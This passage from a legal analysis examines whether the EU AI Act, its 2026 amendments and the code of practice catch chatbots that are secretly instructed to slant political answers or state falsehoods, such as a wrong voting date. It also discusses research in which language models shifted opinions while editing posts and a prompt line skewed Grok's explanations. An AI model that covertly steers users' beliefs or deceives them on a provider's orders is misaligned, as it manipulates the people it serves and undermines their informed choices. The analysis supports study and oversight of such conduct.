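### Three political cases

Suppose the chatbot tells users in the EU that the 2020 US election was stolen. The technique is deceptive, and management wanted people to believe the claim. The third condition is doubtful, because a false belief about a past American election does not lead most Europeans to any particular decision. The harm condition is the one most clearly not met, unless the answers also encourage violence, for example against election officials. A lie about a candidate in a coming European election would at least concern a decision that users are about to make.

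It is hard to show that the undisclosed preference meets any condition except the first. The answers contain no false facts, although the Commission points out that under EU consumer law a company can mislead people even with accurate information, through the way it presents it. An authority could argue that users cannot make an informed decision without knowing that the provider is using the chatbot to influence them, since the guidelines include a system's possible effects on behaviour among the things people need to know. It would still have to explain why a slightly warmer description of one candidate has more than a minor influence. The provider could cite the experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which hidden steering had a tiny effect. Even if some users vote for candidate A as a result, it is hard to call that vote a harm to them or to anyone else.

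The wrong voting date easily meets the first three conditions. The information is false, management wants voters to act on it, and a voter who believes it stays home on election day. The remaining question is whether losing a vote is significant harm.

### Does harm to democratic choice count?

The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It mentions broader harm to society only as something that may accompany these, and says the effects on individuals must be significant in every case. On that reading, neither a lost vote nor a less fair election counts as harm of this kind.

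The Act's own wording is broader, because Article 5 requires "significant harm" without specifying the kind. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only physical or psychological harm, but the legislature dropped that limit. The Act's preamble refers to effects on health and financial interests "in particular", which suggests that other harms can count too, and Article 1 lists democracy among the things the Act protects. The guidelines describe elections as a context where serious harmful consequences are likely. They also treat harm as more serious if it affects many people or is irreversible, and a voter who misses an election cannot vote in it later.

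A good reply is that the Act separately regulates AI systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, which would make little sense if influencing a vote were itself the kind of harm that triggers a ban. This reply works well in the case of the undisclosed preference. It is less convincing for the false date, because that instruction takes away a person's vote instead of trying to win it, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees EU citizens a vote in European and local elections. A court could reasonably hold that losing this vote is significant harm to each of those voters, but a provider could cite the Commission's guidelines against that view.

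The ban may fit the named critic's case better than any of the political cases. The harm can fall on "another person", so the harm requirement is met if users believe the invented conviction and stop doing business with the critic, causing the critic serious financial losses. The health chatbot that lies about a drug interaction is an even clearer case, because the likely harm is physical.

The source filter resembles "misdirection", one of the Commission's examples of a subliminal technique, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people miss other content. But a filter that only protects the owner's reputation will rarely cause the harm needed for the ban to apply.

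When an employee acts alone, management's ignorance is a weak defence because the ban does not depend on intent. The company has a better defence if it had taken appropriate precautions. That would be hard to show if any engineer could rewrite the system prompt without a second person's approval.

### Chatbots intended to influence elections

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. An example would be a chatbot that a party openly offers to win votes for its candidate. Its provider would have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight, among other duties. The Act would not prohibit the chatbot or require it to be neutral.

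It is much less clear that a general assistant with a hidden instruction to favour a candidate belongs in this category. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "as specified in" its instructions for use, advertising and technical documentation. A provider that secretly steers its chatbot will describe it in all of these as a general assistant. In discussing the ban, the Commission similarly observes that a manipulative aim is usually not the purpose for which a company offers its system.

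Read literally, the definition therefore rewards secrecy, because a chatbot openly documented as a campaign tool is high-risk but an assistant whose provider hides the same purpose is not. An authority could object that the definition starts from the provider's intent and that documentation that omits the system prompt is incomplete. That is a sensible reading for a law meant to protect voters, but the authority would have to reconcile it with the words "as specified in". According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and the final version could settle the point in practice. The question is not urgent, because the duties start only on December 2, 2027, after France's next presidential election.

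### What a chatbot has to disclose

Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Whoever uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.

Providers can meet all of these duties without revealing a slant. A chatbot that introduces itself as an AI assistant complies with the first duty even if its system prompt instructs it to favour candidate A. The people whom Velez and colleagues exposed to a hidden campaign already knew they were talking to a chatbot, so they would have learned nothing new from such a notice.

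Under Article 50, a company that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This rule might cover some of Grok's public replies on X, although they come from an account that is plainly Grok's. The rule does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A provider that relies on this exception therefore accepts an editor's responsibility for the text, as with the EU's rules on political advertising.

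The Commission published its final guidelines on Article 50 on July 20, 2026. The changes from the draft are mostly about deepfakes, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations*.

### Duties for model developers

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, publish a summary of the training content, and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. These records could help an investigator determine whether a developer trained the model to promote a political position. But the Act doesn't clearly require developers to test for such training, and a general summary of the training content will rarely reveal it.

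Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on, for example, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

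The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always examine: *harmful manipulation*, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, on a large scale or among important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The code emphasizes long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and it mentions the danger to democratic processes.

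That description fits a hidden political instruction in a popular chatbot more closely than anything in Article 5 does. Signatories have to evaluate their models for this risk, decide how much of it is acceptable and take safety measures. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, which contains these duties.

The code is still poorly suited to cases where a developer steers its own model. It focuses mostly on how persuasive a model is and who might misuse it, but a model needs no exceptional persuasive skill to follow an order to speak better of one candidate. A developer could therefore argue that the risk falls outside the Act's definition, which covers only risks specific to advanced capabilities. That argument is weaker for a chatbot that tailors its case for a candidate to each of millions of users, because that tailoring does depend on advanced capabilities. Like the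 DSA's risk duties, the code also relies on a company to report a danger it may have created on purpose.

### What a company becomes by adding a system prompt

Under the Act, a "provider" is a person or organization that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name or trademark. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. The same company can be both a provider and a deployer.

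A media company that writes a system prompt for another firm's model and offers the result to the public as its own assistant becomes the provider of that chatbot. The other firm remains the provider of the model and keeps the duties described above. If the media company instead puts a vendor's finished chatbot on its website under the vendor's brand and adds a few instructions, it looks more like a deployer. The Act does not specify exactly when writing instructions becomes developing a system, but the name on the product will often determine which role the company has.

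Writing a prompt does not make a company the provider of the underlying model, because it leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning can make it one, but under the Commission's 2025 guidelines this normally requires more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that fine-tunes a large model to be more conservative will usually stay far below that threshold. It can therefore give a model a political slant without taking on a model developer's duties.

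The distinction between providers and deployers matters more for the high-risk rules than for the ban in Article 5, which applies to both. A deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. This could happen to a party that turns a general assistant into a campaign tool.

The model developer may still be responsible when a customer writes the instruction. The Commission expects companies that supply general-purpose systems to prohibit banned uses in their terms and build in reasonable safeguards. They must also act if they learn of misuse, but the Commission does not expect them to monitor everything their customers do.

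### Dates, fines and enforcers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months. It did not postpone the general duty to disclose that one is dealing with AI, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The regulation also amended Article 5, but only to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse, and it left the wording on manipulation unchanged.

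| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | February 2, 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Providers and deployers, depending on the duty | August 2, 2026; providers of older systems had until December 2, 2026, to mark AI-generated content | €15 million or 3% |
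| General-purpose models | Model developers | August 2, 2025; developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Systems intended to influence elections | Mainly providers | December 2, 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A small provider that broke the ban on manipulation would therefore risk a fine of at most 7% of its turnover.

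National market surveillance authorities, which also deal with unsafe products, enforce most of the Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendments, it also has exclusive responsibility for most chatbots that a company builds on its own model, and for AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT and Grok, while a national authority would normally supervise a media company's chatbot built on another company's model.

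The AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff, and order the company to preserve data and explain how a system works. It could use these powers to uncover the prompts, change logs and messages that show why a chatbot gives a certain answer. If a company refuses to cooperate with a binding order, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. As of early December 2026, no publicly known decision had applied the ban to a chatbot's political answers.

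### What an injured person can do

Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the responsible authority. The AI Act does not give that person a right to compensation, and the Commission's guidelines leave liability for harm to other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive and national tort law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

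A breach of the Act can still help a claimant indirectly. German law, for example, allows damages if somebody culpably breaks a law meant to protect people like the claimant. The ban on manipulation may well count as such a law because it aims to protect individuals, though no court has confirmed this. Since July 27, 2026, consumer organizations have also been able to bring collective actions over breaches that harm consumers.

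The AI Office's evidence will be hard for claimants to obtain, because the 2026 amendments allow the Office to use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. But the Office must publish the main content of its decisions, and a published finding that management ordered a falsehood would be very useful to the named critic.

### Is there an accountability gap?

Some scholars think these rules leave most political steering untouched. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) describe a "severe accountability gap" in EU technology law. They studied AI features that mediate communication between people on a social network, such as a button that improves a user's post.

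In the first experiment, nine language models edited or drafted posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. Software scored the opinion in each text before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Despite these instructions, the models shifted opinions in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. This happened even among posts that stayed on the same side of the issue, so a user might accept the edit without noticing the shift.

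The researchers then used a mathematical model to examine how such small changes spread. In each round, everybody's opinion becomes a weighted average of two things: their original opinion, with weight *λ* (their stubbornness), and their neighbours' opinions as the AI presents them, with weight 1 − *λ*. In the simplest version, the AI keeps a share *m* of each opinion and replaces the rest with its own position. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the final shift in the average opinion equals the AI's one-off effect multiplied by

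(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)).

If a population has an average opinion of 0.40 and a stubbornness of 0.3, and an AI keeps 80% of each opinion and pulls the rest towards 0.70, editing everyone's opinion once moves the average by 0.06. The long-run shift is larger by a factor of 0.7 divided by 0.44, or about 1.6, so the average eventually settles near 0.50. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect. That figure comes from the most favourable settings and depends on the assumption that people keep averaging their opinions with their neighbours'. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not measure whether real users do this in response to AI edits.

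Their third experiment is the most relevant to deliberate steering. When a user clicks X's "Explain this post" button, Grok writes three short pieces of context. The researchers copied X's published prompt and had Grok explain 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, five times each. Another AI model classified the resulting 1,170 statements. Of the statements about posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. Of those about posts against abortion rights, most supported the post's position and only 4% opposed it.

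The researchers then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. The bias was no longer statistically significant without the guideline asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". This is good evidence that one line written by the company caused most of the slant, at least in this reconstruction, which used posts from 2016 on one topic. The result does not show that X wanted a slant on abortion, because the line does not mention abortion. X also published the line, so it was not a secret instruction.

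Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that such biases are problematic but legal. They argue that the AI Act does not clearly require developers to test for them and that biased answers are probably not a systemic risk. They also argue that the high-risk category requires an intention to influence votes, and that Article 50 is about disclosing the use of AI. They doubt that the DSA's risk duties apply either.

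The study's legal analysis describes the AI Act as not yet in force, although the ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025 and Article 50 since August 2026. It also does not discuss Article 5 or the code of practice's category of harmful manipulation. Including them would change little for the biases in the study. Nobody has shown that Grok's explanations were false or caused anyone significant harm, so Article 5 would not prohibit them, and an unplanned editing bias is hardly the *strategic* distortion of beliefs that the code describes.

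The claim of a gap is too broad when providers insert content deliberately. Instructing a chatbot to give a false voting date at least arguably breaks Article 5, and a developer that has signed the code could not easily ignore a plan to covertly shift the beliefs of millions of users. Other European laws already cover the invented conviction and the false promise of neutrality. A gap does exist where a provider quietly favors one candidate but states only facts and never claims to be neutral. The AI Act neither forbids that preference nor requires the provider to disclose it.

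Whether the EU should close this gap is a political question. Newspaper readers can usually find out a paper's political slant, but many chatbot users have no way to find out a chatbot's. Requiring providers to publish system prompts would reduce that difference, except where the slant comes from training.
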